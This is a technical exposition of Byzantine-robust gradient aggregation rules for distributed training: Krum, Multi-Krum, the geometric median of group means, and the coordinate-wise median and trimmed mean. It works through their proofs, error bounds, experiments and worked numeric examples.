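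The harder case is a Byzantine winner, Bₖ, which the attackers may have chosen after seeing every honest vector. Blanchard and colleagues use the fact that it won:

1. The score of Bₖ is no higher than the score of any honest vector Vᵢ.
2. At least n − 2f − 2 of the neighbours of Bₖ are honest. Leaving out its distances to other Byzantine vectors can only reduce the sum, so its squared distances to its honest neighbours add up to at most s(i).
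3. Some of the distances in s(i) may be distances from Vᵢ to Byzantine vectors. However, there are n − f − 1 other honest vectors and Vᵢ has only n − f − 2 neighbours, so at least one honest vector is not a neighbour. It is at least as far from Vᵢ as every neighbour, and its distance can replace each of the Byzantine ones.
4. The resulting bound on the distance from Bₖ to its honest neighbours contains only distances between honest vectors.

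The third step limits how many neighbours a score can count. If a score counted n − f neighbours, those of Vᵢ could include every other honest vector and a Byzantine one, and no honest distance would be left to replace the Byzantine one.

The preprint compares this argument to the one for the median. The median stays within the range of the honest values even when a Byzantine worker supplies it. Similarly, Krum can select a Byzantine vector only if it lies close to honest vectors. Krum's guarantee is looser, though, because its output can lie outside the range of the honest vectors by a distance that depends on their spread.

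### How much noise Krum tolerates

Blanchard and colleagues quantify this argument by taking expected values. The score s(i) contains at most n − f − 2 distances to honest vectors, which contribute at most (n − f − 2)·2dσ². It also contains at most f distances to Byzantine vectors. Each of these is replaced by an honest distance, which is at most the sum of all n − f − 1 honest distances from Vᵢ, so together they add at most f(n − f − 1)·2dσ². Dividing the total by n − 2f − 2, the smallest possible number of honest neighbours, gives a bound for the case where a given Byzantine vector wins.

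Any of the f Byzantine vectors might win, so the proof multiplies this bound by f. It then adds 2dσ² for each of the n − f possible honest winners. The total is η²dσ², where

η(n, f) = √( 2·( n − f + [f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1)] / (n − 2f − 2) ) ).

(This η is a property of Krum and has nothing to do with the step size, for which Blanchard and colleagues write γₜ.) Krum is (α, f)-Byzantine resilient if n > 2f + 2 and

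η(n, f)·√d·σ < ‖g‖,

and the angle is given by sin α = η(n, f)·√d·σ/‖g‖. In words, the gradient must be more than η times as long as the typical noise in it. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) calls this a VN condition, short for variance-to-norm, and lists a similar one for each rule in its experiments.

For n = 7 and f = 2, the formula gives η = √54, or about 7.35. If g is (1, 1), the honest vectors in the example have a mean squared distance of 0.04 from it, so the typical noise is 0.2. The left side of the condition is then 7.35 × 0.2 = 1.47, while ‖g‖ is only 1.41. The example narrowly fails the condition, yet Krum still chooses well. The condition is sufficient for resilience but not necessary.

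The condition is harder to meet in larger systems. With 100 workers, η is about 14 for one Byzantine worker, 21 for ten and 59 for thirty. η grows like √n if f stays fixed and like n if f is a fixed share of the workers. Honest workers can compensate by averaging over larger batches, since a batch of b samples divides the noise by √b. But if the noise in a single sample's gradient is as large as g, each worker needs more than η² samples per round. That is more than 54 samples for the seven workers, and more than 3,500 for the hundred workers with thirty Byzantine ones.

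Much of this requirement comes from the proof. Krum selects only one vector, but the proof adds up the bounds for every vector it could select. As a result, η is √(2n) even with no Byzantine workers, and it grows with each honest worker added.

The proof also has a gap. It measures the distance from Krum's output to the average of its honest neighbours, and assumes that this average has expected value g. This would be correct for a fixed group of honest workers, but the choice of neighbours depends on the gradients the workers sent. Suppose there is one parameter, honest gradients are 0 nine times out of ten and 10 otherwise, and a fifth of the workers are Byzantine and send 0. Then g is 1, but with many workers the output and all its neighbours are almost always 0.

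The result still holds, because a shorter argument avoids the problem. An honest vector's score is the sum of its n − f − 2 smallest squared distances to other vectors, so it cannot exceed the sum of its squared distances to any n − f − 2 other honest vectors. This bound includes no distances to Byzantine vectors. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) makes a similar comparison for a slightly modified Krum.

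For the original rule, let a be the distance from the output to the average of its honest neighbours, and b the distance from that average to g. The expected value of a² is at most 2dσ²(n − f − 2)/(n − 2f − 2), and that of b² is at most dσ²(n − f)/(n − 2f − 2). Since (a + b)² is at most 2a² + 2b², the expected squared distance from the output to g is at most

dσ²·(6(n − f) − 8)/(n − 2f − 2).

This is smaller than η²dσ² whenever f is at least 1. For n = 7 and f = 2, the factor falls from 7.35 to √22, or about 4.69. The example then satisfies the condition, since 0.94 is well below 1.41.

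### From one round to convergence

Resilience in this sense concerns a single round. Blanchard and colleagues also proved that, with probability one, the gradient tends to zero over the course of training if several further assumptions hold:

- The loss is never negative and has three continuous derivatives. It does not have to be convex.
- The step sizes γₜ have an infinite sum, but their squares have a finite one, as with γₜ = 1/t.
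- The second, third and fourth moments of honest gradients grow no faster than the same powers of ‖θ‖, the length of the parameter vector.
- Far from the origin, g stays above some minimum length and points roughly away from the origin, so that descent steps bring the parameters back.
- At every θ, η(n, f)·√d·σ is at most ‖g‖·sin α, for one fixed angle α below 90°.

The proof uses only Krum's (α, f)-resilience, so it covers any rule with that property. A gradient of zero does not guarantee a minimum, but the corresponding theorems for ordinary stochastic gradient descent with a non-convex loss have the same limitation.

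The last assumption is hard to satisfy, because g vanishes at a minimum and the noise usually does not. Blanchard and colleagues therefore take the theorem to show only that training reaches a nearly flat region, where ‖g‖ is no larger than η(n, f)·√d·σ.

### Using more than one gradient

Krum keeps only one of the n gradients in each round. If all workers are honest, the average of their gradients has a variance of dσ²/n, while a single gradient has a variance of dσ². Krum therefore loses much of the benefit of having many workers. According to *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning* (2019), it can need up to n times as many steps as averaging when nobody attacks.

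The preprint's remedy is m-Krum, which picks a vector with Krum, removes it from the list, and repeats until it has m vectors, which it then averages. Blanchard and colleagues sketched a proof that m-Krum is resilient under the same noise condition, provided that n is large enough and n − m > 2f + 2. With 20 workers, six of them Byzantine, m can be at most 5. m-Krum takes about m times as long as Krum.

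The version of the paper presented at the NIPS machine-learning conference in December 2017 uses a rule that needs less computation, Multi-Krum. The server computes the scores once and averages the m vectors with the lowest scores. Setting m = 1 gives Krum, and m = n gives the plain average. In the seven-gradient example, m = 5 selects exactly the honest vectors and returns their mean, (1, 1). With m = 6, the average includes one Byzantine vector and shrinks to about (0.17, 0.17).

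In the preprint, Blanchard and colleagues described finding a proof for Multi-Krum as an open problem. *Supplementary proofs*, an appendix to the 2019 paper on the AGGREGATHOR system, presents a proof for a weak form of Byzantine resilience, along with a proof of convergence. Bareilles and colleagues describe their 2026 result as the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust, but they use a different definition of robustness, which bounds the worst-case error relative to the spread of the honest vectors.

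Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2020) describe another variant, 1−p Krum, in their patent application for Krum, *Byzantine Tolerant Gradient Descent For Distributed Machine Learning With Adversaries*. In round t, the server averages all the vectors with probability 1/t and otherwise uses Krum. This is meant to make learning fast at the start, when averaging is likely, and safe later. They argue that the variant converges much as Krum does, because the probability of using Krum tends to one.

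That argument does not work against an attacker who can send anything. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without bound, so if the server makes each choice independently, it will keep returning to averaging, about seven times in the first 500 rounds. In any of those rounds, one Byzantine worker can move the parameters anywhere.

### The experiments

Blanchard and colleagues presented Krum at NIPS as the first provably Byzantine-resilient algorithm for distributed stochastic gradient descent. They tested it on two small problems, spam filtering with the Spambase collection of 4,601 emails and handwritten digit recognition with MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 training images. The main model was a multilayer perceptron, which is a plain neural network, with two hidden layers.

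There were two kinds of attacker. "Gaussian" workers sent random vectors whose entries had mean zero and standard deviation 200. "Omniscient" workers computed an accurate gradient from the whole dataset, reversed its direction and multiplied it by a large factor.

In the first test, 20 workers trained the spam filter and each honest worker used batches of only three emails. Without attackers, averaging learned faster than Krum. When a third of the workers were Gaussian attackers, averaging did not converge, while Krum performed as it had without them.

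In a second test, Blanchard and colleagues measured how much accuracy Krum loses in exchange for this protection. They compared the error after 500 rounds for different batch sizes, with either no attackers or 45% of workers acting as omniscient attackers. Averaging without attackers had the lowest error when batches were small. Once each worker used 20 samples per batch, Krum under attack was as accurate as averaging without attackers, on both the emails and the digits.

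If this test also used 20 workers, the 45% share was just outside the theorem, because nine workers were Byzantine and 2f + 2 was equal to n, while the theorem requires it to be smaller. Krum succeeded anyway, because the omniscient vectors were so long that the distance to even one honest neighbour gave them a very high score.

Multi-Krum closed most of the remaining gap. With m = n − f and a third of the workers Byzantine, it trained the spam filter as efficiently as averaging did with none. Blanchard and colleagues report a similar result for a convolutional network, a type designed for images, which they trained on MNIST with 45% omniscient attackers. They also compared the variants on the spam task:

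| Rule | No attackers | One third Gaussian attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | Among the fastest | No improvement over time |
| Multi-Krum | Among the fastest | Best of all the rules |
| 1−p Krum | Slower | Robust |
| Krum | Slowest, with the medoid | Robust |
| Medoid | Slowest, with Krum | Robust |

The good result for 1−p Krum is little evidence that it is safe, because Gaussian attackers do not hold back their worst vectors until the rounds in which the server averages.

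The conference reviewers of Blanchard and colleagues' paper found the experiments less convincing than the theory. One pointed out that both datasets fit easily on a single machine, and that 500 rounds of 100 samples each are less than one pass through MNIST. The comparison at round 500 may therefore have come too early to show the extra precision of averaging, which learns from every worker's batch in each round, while Krum learns from only one. The same reviewer asked how the server would know f, which it needs to set m = n − f.

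Another reviewer voted against the paper. Without attacks, Krum did much worse than averaging, and it proved useful only when a third of the workers were Byzantine, so the reviewer expected averaging to remain competitive at realistic failure rates. The experiments do not support that conclusion because they did not test lower rates. Averaging remains competitive at low failure rates only if the faults are mild, since even a single Gaussian attacker among 20 workers adds noise with a standard deviation of 10 to every coordinate of the average, and a worker that sends larger numbers does more damage.

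A more serious limitation is that both kinds of attacker sent vectors far from the honest ones, and Krum rejects distant vectors most easily. The proof for Krum shows that it can select a Byzantine vector only if that vector is close to the honest ones, and these experiments did not test that case.

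## The geometric median of group means

Krum uses only one worker's gradient. In a preprint of May 2017, Chen and colleagues instead averaged gradients within small groups of workers, then took the geometric median of the group averages. They learned of the Krum paper while preparing their own. Krum's theorem shows that training ends up in a nearly flat region, but it gives no convergence rate. Chen and colleagues wanted to know how close the parameters come to θ*, the parameters with the lowest expected loss on new data, and how many rounds and samples this takes.

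### The algorithm

Before training starts, the server divides the n workers into k groups of equal size. In each round, every worker sends the gradient computed on all s of its samples. The server averages the gradients within each group, takes the geometric median of the k averages, and uses that median for the gradient step.

With k = 1, there is only one average, so the rule is the plain mean. With k = n, every worker is its own group, and the rule is the geometric median of the gradients themselves. The seven-gradient example allows only these two options, because k has to divide n and seven is prime. The plain mean is (−0.43, −0.43), and the geometric median is about (0.94, 0.91). If g is (1, 1), a short step with the geometric median lowers the loss by about 1.85 times the step size, slightly less than the 1.9 with Krum. Even if the two attackers send (−400, −400) instead of (−4, −4),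 the geometric median is still (0.94, 0.91) to two decimals.

### How far bad groups can move the median

The guarantee rests on a lemma about the k group averages. Suppose that at least a share 1 − a of them lie within a distance r of g, where a is less than one half. The geometric median then lies within

2(1 − a)r/(1 − 2a)

of g. This is the bound derived earlier for the breakdown point, with k groups in place of n workers and ak bad groups in place of f Byzantine workers.

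Minsker (2013), in *Geometric median and robust estimation in Banach spaces*, had already proved a smaller factor for ordinary Euclidean distance. His argument uses the pull of each point. At the geometric median, the unit vectors pointing towards the k points cancel out. (A small adjustment covers the case where the median is itself one of the points.) If the median's distance D from g is greater than r, the direction to a good point differs from the direction to g by an angle whose sine is at most r/D. Each good point therefore pulls towards g with a strength of at least √(1 − r²/D²), while a bad point can pull away from g with a strength of at most 1. The pulls can cancel only if

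(1 − a)·√(1 − r²/D²) ≤ a,

and solving for D gives D ≤ (1 − a)r/√(1 − 2a). The two factors differ a great deal when many groups are bad:

| Share of bad groups, a | Factor used by Chen and colleagues | Minsker's factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 2.5 | 1.02 |
| 1/3 | 4 | 1.15 |
| 0.40 | 6 | 1.34 |
| 0.48 | 26 | 2.6 |

Chen and colleagues used the larger factor, whose proof extends easily to a median that the server computes only approximately. The choice affects the constants in their theorem but not how the error depends on N, d or k.

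### Choosing the number of groups

Suppose two of twelve workers are Byzantine. If the server forms six groups of two, the Byzantine workers can contaminate at most two groups, so a = 1/3. If the four clean averages lie within r of g, the median lies within 4r of g.

If the server forms four groups of three, the two Byzantine workers may contaminate half the groups, and the lemma no longer applies. They can then control the output, because each can make its own group's average equal to the same vector U, for any U they choose, as shown earlier for the plain mean. Call the two clean averages P and Q. For any point y, the distances from y to U and to P add up to at least the distance between U and P, and the same is true of U and Q. The total distance from y to the four averages is therefore smallest when y = U, so the server uses U.

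Twelve groups of one would tolerate five Byzantine workers, but larger groups reduce noise. Averaging b independent honest gradients divides their typical error by √b, which makes r smaller. With 1,000 workers, two of them Byzantine, the ungrouped median has a bound of about 2r, where r is now the typical error of one worker. With five groups of 200, a = 0.4 and the bound is about 6r/√200, or 0.42r. This comparison is rough because the lemma requires all the clean averages to lie within the stated distance, and some will have larger errors than is typical. With only twelve workers, the benefit is doubtful. Going from twelve groups to six raises the bound from 2.5r to 2.8r with the larger factor, but lowers it from 1.02r to 0.82r with Minsker's.

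Chen and colleagues therefore recommend k = 1 if no worker is Byzantine, and otherwise a k of about 2(1 + ε)f, where ε is a small positive constant. The margin ε allows for groups of honest workers with unrepresentative data. For example, if 100 workers are split into 25 groups of four and ten workers are Byzantine, 15 groups are clean even when the ten are all in different groups, and a majority needs only 13. Two clean groups can have misleading data without invalidating the lemma, although the factor then rises from 6 to 26.

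Yin and colleagues object that the algorithm fails if each group contains one Byzantine worker. In fact, one in half of the groups is enough, as the example with four groups shows. But that takes at least k/2 Byzantine workers, and the server picks k to be larger than 2f, so the objection does not contradict the theorem. Grouping does reduce the number of Byzantine workers the algorithm can tolerate. In the example with 100 workers, 13 Byzantine workers can defeat the 25 groups, whereas it would take 50 to defeat the ungrouped median. The server must also know an upper limit on f before it forms the groups, which Chen and colleagues assume it does. If f may be close to n/2, each group can contain only one worker, and the benefit of averaging is lost.

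### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem assumes that all N samples are i.i.d. and makes further assumptions about the loss:

- The expected loss is strongly convex. Away from θ*, it rises at least as fast as (L/2)·‖θ − θ*‖² for some positive L.
- Its gradient changes smoothly, by at most M times the distance between two parameter vectors.
- The gradients of single samples are sub-exponential, which means that extreme values become rarer at least exponentially fast.
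- The gradients of single samples also change smoothly with θ, at least with high probability.

Assuming strong convexity rules out neural networks, which Krum's theorem allows. The assumption applies only to the expected loss, however. Two of the three researchers, Su and Xu, point out in a follow-up, *Securing Distributed Gradient Descent in High Dimensional Statistical Learning* (2018), that the loss on the actual samples may be far from convex.

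Under these assumptions, with high probability, the distance between the parameters and θ* shrinks by a constant factor per round until it is of order

√(dk/N).

In linear regression with normally distributed data and a step size of 1/2, the factor is at most 0.933, so the part of the error that comes from the starting point at least halves every ten rounds. The number of rounds needed grows only logarithmically with the number of samples, N. With 100 times as many samples, the final error is ten times smaller, and about 33 more rounds are enough to reach it.

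The formula shows that the error grows with k. With 100 parameters and a million samples spread over 100 workers, and ignoring the constant factor, the error is 0.01 for k = 1, which is safe only if every worker is honest. It rises to 0.05 with 25 groups and 0.1 with 100 groups of one. A single worker could also achieve 0.1 with its own 10,000 samples, so the theorem guarantees no gain in accuracy from having many workers unless the server groups them.

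It also requires each group to have enough data, with N/k at least a constant times d·log(N/k). This is much easier to satisfy than the requirement in *Distributed Robust Learning* that every machine have enough data to fit a whole model. Suppose 10,000 phones hold 100 samples each and the model has 1,000 parameters. If 20 phones are Byzantine, the server can form 50 groups of 200 phones, each with 20,000 samples in total. But this advantage shrinks as f grows. If a tenth of the workers are Byzantine and k = 2.5f, a group has only four workers, so each worker again needs a number of samples roughly proportional to d.

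With k proportional to f, the error is of order √(df/N), while the best possible error without faults is of order √(d/N). Chen and colleagues suspected that the extra factor of √f came from their algorithm or their proof rather than the problem itself. Su and Xu confirmed this by replacing the geometric median with a filter. Their server finds the direction in which the received gradients are most spread out, reduces the weight of those farthest out along it, and repeats. The error falls to the order of √(f/N) + √(d/N), which matches the fault-free rate as long as f is at most proportional to d. But the filter works only if at most a quarter of the workers are Byzantine and the total number of samples is at least of order d², ignoring logarithmic factors. By then, the coordinate-wise rules of Yin and colleagues had also improved on the error for small d.

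Neither theorem comes with experiments on real data. Linear regression appears in the 2017 paper only as a case where the assumptions provably hold.

### A fixed dataset instead of fresh samples

Blanchard and colleagues assume that honest workers draw new random samples in every round. Once the server announces θ, the honest gradients are independent of one another and equal g on average, whatever happened in earlier rounds. The proof can therefore treat each round separately.

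In Chen and colleagues' method, the workers use the same s samples in every round. The first step depends on those samples, so the new parameters θ₁ do too. As a result, when the workers compute their gradients at θ₁, their errors are no longer independent.

Byzantine workers make this problem worse, since they know all N samples and can influence the parameters. For any θ chosen in advance, it may be extremely unlikely that half of the groups have misleading data. But there are so many possible values of θ that this may well happen at some of them. Ordinary gradient descent would probably never come near such a value, whereas attackers can calculate one and push the parameters towards it.

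The proof deals with this by requiring the groups to be accurate at all values of θ at once. It treats the average gradient of a group's data as a function of θ, and calls the group good if the error of this function is small everywhere. The argument has three steps:

1. Cover the space of possible parameters with a finite grid, so that every θ is close to a grid point.
2. Bound the error at each grid point. The grid does not depend on the samples, so standard results for independent data apply.
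3. Use the smoothness of the gradients to extend the bound to the points in between.

The number of grid points grows exponentially with d, but the probability of a large error at any one of them falls exponentially with the number of samples in the group. A group with somewhat more than d samples is therefore likely to be accurate on the whole grid, which is why the theorem has a requirement on N/k. The theorem assumes sub-exponential gradients to get this exponential fall, although at a single θ the median of means needs only a finite variance. Chen and colleagues note that weaker assumptions might do, but would give looser bounds.

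If at least (1 − a)k + f groups have good data, the rest of the proof involves no probability. The attackers can contaminate at most f of these groups in a round, so at least (1 − a)k of the averages that the server computes are accurate. By the lemma, the geometric median then misses g by at most ξ₁ + ξ₂·‖θ − θ*‖, where ξ₁ and ξ₂ are small numbers that shrink as N/k grows. With a step size of η = L/(2M²), the new distance from θ* is at most

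(√(1 − L²/(4M²)) + ηξ₂) · (old distance) + ηξ₁.

If the factor in front of the old distance is below 1, the distance keeps shrinking until it is proportional to ξ₁. This holds wherever the attackers have pushed the parameters. It also holds if they take over a different set of f workers in every round, because whether a group's data are good does not depend on who controls its workers.

The more realistic setting depends on the application. Su and Xu observe that fresh samples in every round would require each worker's dataset to keep growing during training. Full gradients also suit federated learning, where communication is the bottleneck. Chen and colleagues cite tests by Google in which stochastic gradient descent needed 10 to 100 times as much communication.

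Computing full gradients requires a pass through all the data in every round. Taking medians of fresh batches instead would not necessarily require less computation. Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li estimate in *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2018) that for a loss that is convex but not strongly convex, reaching an error of 0.01 this way takes about 10,000 sample gradients per worker in each of at least 100 rounds, ignoring constants. In their own method, each worker computes only one sample gradient per round. The server averages each worker's gradients over time and excludes workers whose averages differ too much from the others'.

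### Computing the geometric median

*Geometric Median in Nearly Linear Time* (Cohen, Lee and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots can express the geometric median, even for five points. The server therefore has to approximate it.

Weiszfeld published the best-known method in 1937. It starts from any point, weights each vector by one divided by its distance from that point, moves to the weighted average, and repeats from there. In the seven-gradient example, the first three steps from the plain mean of (−0.43, −0.43) lead to (0.30, 0.30), (0.68, 0.68) and (0.83, 0.83). The vectors at (−4, −4) lose influence as the estimate moves away from them.

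Weiszfeld's method can be slow and may not converge. For example, if the estimate lands exactly on one of the vectors, that vector's weight becomes infinite. The version in *FedSECA* (2024) avoids this by replacing very small distances with a fixed minimum, and it stops after three steps. Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, use a similar version to combine models trained on phones, in a system where cryptography lets the server see only averages. Each step therefore requires another exchange with the phones, and the method needs three times as much communication as plain averaging. A server that receives the gradients directly can take all the steps without further communication.

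An approximate median gives attackers a new way to move the estimate. Suppose the server accepts any point whose total distance to the vectors is within 1% of the minimum. If the two attackers in the example send (−4000, −4000), the minimum total is over 11,000, so the server accepts totals up to about 113 above it. Each unit the estimate moves from the honest vectors towards the attackers adds only 3 to the total, because five distances grow and two shrink. The server could therefore accept a point about 38 units away from the honest vectors.

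Chen and colleagues account for this in their version of the lemma. If the total may exceed the minimum T by up to γT, the bound on the median's error grows by γT/((1 − 2a)k). To keep this term small, the server first discards any group average longer than a threshold proportional to d, which clean averages are very unlikely to exceed. It then computes the median with γ = 1/N. The extra error is of order d/N, which is negligible compared with √(dk/N).

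They compute the geometric median with an algorithm by Cohen and colleagues whose running time is proportional to kd·log³(1/γ). The server's work per round is then of order nd + fd·log³N. For a fixed f, this grows almost in proportion to the number of workers, whereas Krum's n²d grows with the square of that number. These formulas show how the work grows, not how long a round takes, and Pillutla and colleagues consider it unclear whether the algorithm is usable in practice.

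## The coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean

The guarantee for the geometric median of group means is weaker than what honest workers could achieve, and in 2017 nobody knew how much of that loss was unavoidable. Robustness alone is easy to get, as Yin and colleagues remark, because a server that always outputs zero is immune to Byzantine workers, though it learns nothing. In March 2018 they asked how accurate any Byzantine-robust method can be with a given amount of data, and showed that two simple rules come close to the limit, at least when the model has few parameters. One of the four researchers, Yudong Chen, had also worked on the geometric-median rule.

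### Sorting one coordinate at a time

Both rules treat the n gradients as d separate lists of n numbers. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each list. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean removes the βn largest and the βn smallest numbers from each list and averages the rest.

In the seven-gradient example, each coordinate contains the values −4, −4, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. The middle value is 0.9, so the median is (0.9, 0.9). With β = 2/7, trimming leaves 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, whose average is also 0.9. No worker sent (0.9, 0.9). The median takes its first entry from the worker that sent (0.9, 1.1) and its second from the worker that sent (1.0, 0.9). If g is (1, 1), a short step with (0.9, 0.9) lowers the loss by 1.8 times the step size, compared with 1.9 for Krum and 1.85 for the geometric median.

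Lowering an input never raises the coordinate-wise median or trimmed mean, so two attackers do the most damage by sending extremely low or extremely high values. Even then, both coordinates of the output stay between 0.9 and 1.1.

Trimming each coordinate separately can produce a point outside the convex hull of the honest vectors, as the example with probability vectors showed. This makes the method unsuitable for agreement on vectors, but Yin and colleagues only need the output to be close to g.

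Xie, Koyejo and Gupta had proposed the same median in *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (February 2018), calling it the "marginal median". They note that the server can compute it in about nd operations on average, whereas Krum needs about n²d. They also considered faults that affect single numbers instead of whole workers. Suppose the server receives seven gradients, and a bad network has corrupted one entry in each, every time in a different coordinate. Krum outputs one of the received vectors, so its output contains a bad entry. The coordinate-wise median still works, because each coordinate has at most one bad value among the seven.

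Another of their rules, mean-around-median, averages the n − f values closest to the median in each coordinate. In the seven-gradient example, those are the five honest values, so the result is (1, 1). In Xie and colleagues' tests on MNIST with 20 workers and no attackers, mean-around-median learned as fast as averaging. The median was slightly slower, and Krum and the medoid were the slowest.

### The best accuracy any method can reach

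For strongly convex losses, Yin and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee an error smaller than the order of

(f/n)/√s + 1/√(ns),

leaving out the dependence on d. The second term is the ordinary sampling error of N = ns honest samples. The first term is the price of having Byzantine workers. An average over one worker's samples has a typical error of order 1/√s, and the attackers can bias the result by about a share f/n of that.

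If the share of Byzantine workers stays the same, adding workers reduces only the second term. But the first term is smaller when f is below √n. Ignoring constants, ten Byzantine workers among 100, or 100 among 10,000, therefore only double the error that would exist without them.

The proof of the first term uses the simplest learning problem, estimating the mean of a normal distribution. Each honest worker reports the average of its s samples, and the proof compares two cases with slightly different true means. The honest reports follow a bell curve in both cases, but the curve is slightly further to the right in the second. In the first case, the Byzantine workers send values where the second curve is higher than the first, and in the second case they send values where it is lower. With the right proportions, the mixture of honest and Byzantine reports has the same distribution in both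 cases, so the server cannot tell the cases apart however many workers it has.

If a tenth of the workers are Byzantine, this works when the two means are 0.28 standard errors apart, where one standard error, σ/√s, is the typical error of a single worker's average. Any answer is then wrong by at least 0.14 standard errors in one of the two cases. As the Byzantine share approaches one half, the two means can be arbitrarily far apart, as in the earlier argument with camps at −1 and +1. (For convenience, the proof makes each worker Byzantine with probability f/n instead of fixing their number at f. Yin and colleagues believe that the result extends to a fixed number.)

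### How a median can be more accurate than one worker

Earlier analyses of medians of averages did not come close to this limit. Even when every worker was honest, their error bounds were of the same order as one worker's error, 1/√s, because they did not account for honest workers' errors falling on both sides of the truth and largely cancelling.

Minsker and Strawn (2017), in *Distributed Statistical Estimation and Rates of Convergence in Normal Approximation*, found a way to use this cancellation. For a million samples in 1,000 groups, the best previous bound on the median of means was of order N^(−1/4), or about 0.03. Theirs was of order N^(−1/2), or 0.001. They did not consider adversarial outliers or repeated gradient steps, so Yin and colleagues had to add both. For a single coordinate, the argument runs as follows:

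1. An average of s samples is approximately normal and therefore almost symmetric around the true mean. About half of the honest averages should fall below it. The Berry–Esseen theorem limits the deviation from one half to 0.4748·γ/√s, where γ = E|X − μ|³/σ³ is the absolute skewness of a single sample X with mean μ.
2. The number of honest workers is finite, so the actual share below the true mean varies randomly, by an amount of order 1/√(n − f).
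3. The Byzantine workers can change the share by at most f/n.
4. The median is the point that has half of the reports below it. Near the centre of a bell curve, moving by one standard error changes the share below by about 0.4. A deviation of δ in the share therefore moves the median by about 2.5δ standard errors.

Adding the three deviations and multiplying by σ/√s gives an error of order

(f/n)/√s + 1/√(ns) + 1/s.

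Suppose ten of 100 workers are Byzantine and all send extremely low values. The median of the 100 reports then lies between the 40th and 41st of the 90 honest ones. If the workers' averages are normally distributed, that is about 0.14 standard errors below the centre, which is exactly the lower bound on the bias. For such averages and many workers, no rule can therefore guarantee a smaller bias than the median does.

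The extra term, 1/s, is present even without attackers, because the median of a skewed distribution differs from its mean. For example, an exponential distribution with mean 1 has a long tail on the right. Averages of ten samples from it also have mean 1, but their median is 0.967. With more and more honest workers, the coordinate-wise median would approach 0.967 instead of 1. The gap is roughly 1/(3s), so it shrinks as each worker collects more data. In general, the 1/s term no longer matters once s is at least of order n.

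### Why trimming avoids the extra term

The proof for the trimmed mean does not use symmetry. In each coordinate, the sum of the values that survive trimming equals the sum of all honest values, minus the honest values that the server trimmed, plus the Byzantine values that survived. Let t be the error of the honest average and r the largest error of any honest worker. The server trims at most 2βn honest values. If β is at least f/n, at most βn Byzantine values survive, and all of them lie within the honest range. The error is therefore at most

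(t + 3βr)/(1 − 2β).

In the seven-gradient example, with g = (1, 1), t is 0 and r is 0.2, so the bound for each coordinate is 0.4. The actual error is 0.1.

Apart from logarithmic factors, t shrinks like 1/√(ns) and r like 1/√s, so the trimmed mean has an error of order β/√s + 1/√(ns). If the server sets β to f/n, or to a fixed multiple of it, this error matches the lower bound. *Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression* (2026) uses the same argument, which depends only on the average and the range of the honest values.

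The bound depends on r, the largest error among all honest workers, so one honest worker with an extreme average can make it useless. For the trimmed mean, Yin and colleagues therefore assume that the entries of single-sample gradients are sub-exponential, as Chen and colleagues did for the geometric median. The coordinate-wise median ignores how far away the extreme values are, so for this rule they assume only bounded variance and bounded absolute skewness. The median also has no β to set, whereas the trimmed mean is safe only if the server knows an upper limit on f/n.

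### Comparing the error rates

The following table compares the orders of error for 100 workers, ten of them Byzantine, ignoring constants and the number of parameters. The last two columns differ only in how many samples each worker has.

| Method | Order of error | s = 1,000 | s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average, all workers honest | 1/√(ns) | 0.0032 | 0.032 |
| Trimmed mean | (f/n)/√s + 1/√(ns) | 0.0063 | 0.063 |
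| Median | (f/n)/√s + 1/√(ns) + 1/s | 0.0073 | 0.163 |
| Geometric median of group means | √(f/n)/√s + 1/√(ns) | 0.0132 | 0.132 |
| One honest worker alone | 1/√s | 0.032 | 0.316 |

With 1,000 samples per worker, the two new rules have about half the error of the grouped geometric median, because the first term of their error bounds contains f/n instead of its square root. With ten samples per worker, the median loses this advantage because 1/s becomes the largest term, but the trimmed mean keeps it. The trimmed mean's guarantee remains meaningful even with only a few samples per worker.

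These rates omit constants that can reverse the ranking of the two new rules. If the workers' averages are normally distributed and ten of 100 workers send extremely low values, the median moves by 0.14 standard errors. The trimmed mean with β = 0.1 moves by 0.21 standard errors, because it also discards the ten highest honest values.

When nobody attacks, the median is the less precise of the two, needing 57% more observations to match the mean. *Variance Reduced Median-of-Means Estimator for Byzantine-Robust Distributed Inference* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) corrects the median using several other quantiles of the workers' averages, such as the first and third quartiles. With many quantiles, the estimator needs only about 5% more data to match the mean.

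### What happens with many parameters

For strongly convex losses, training with either rule converges in the same way as with the geometric median. Yin and colleagues also cover non-convex losses and convex losses that are not strongly convex. For non-convex losses, they guarantee that training reaches a point where the size of the gradient is of the same order as the aggregation rule's error. This result seems to cover neural networks, which the theorem of Chen and colleagues does not.

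For the median, however, all of these theorems require

f/n + √(d·log(1 + N·L̂·D)/(n − f)) + 0.4748·S/√s < 1/2,

where S is an upper limit on the absolute skewness, D is the diameter of the region that contains the parameters, and L̂ measures how quickly gradients change. The second term comes from the grid of parameter values that Chen and colleagues also used. There, the grid meant that each group needed more samples than the model has parameters. The proof for the median counts workers on either side of the truth, so it needs more honest workers than parameters. More precisely, n − f must exceed 4d times the logarithm.

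Neural networks do not satisfy this condition, and neither do much smaller models. A logistic regression that sorts MNIST images into ten digits has 7,850 parameters. Yin and colleagues tested this model with 40 workers, but even without the logarithm, the theorem would require over 31,000 honest ones.

The theorem for the trimmed mean has no such condition, but its error bound includes a factor of d. For the same model with 40 workers, 1,500 images each and β = 0.05, the bound on the gradient error is about 42v, ignoring constants and logarithms, where v measures the noise in one entry of a single-sample gradient. One honest worker's gradient typically differs from g by at most 2.3v, so the guarantee is valid but too weak to be useful for a model of this size.

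Yin, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, write out how the errors of three rules depend on d:

| Rule | Order of gradient error |
|---|---|
| Median | (f/n)·√d/√s + d/√(ns) + √d/s |
| Trimmed mean | (f/n)·d/√s + d/√(ns) |
| Iterative filtering | √(f/n)/√s + √d/√(ns) |
| Lower bound for any rule | (f/n)/√s + √d/√(ns) |

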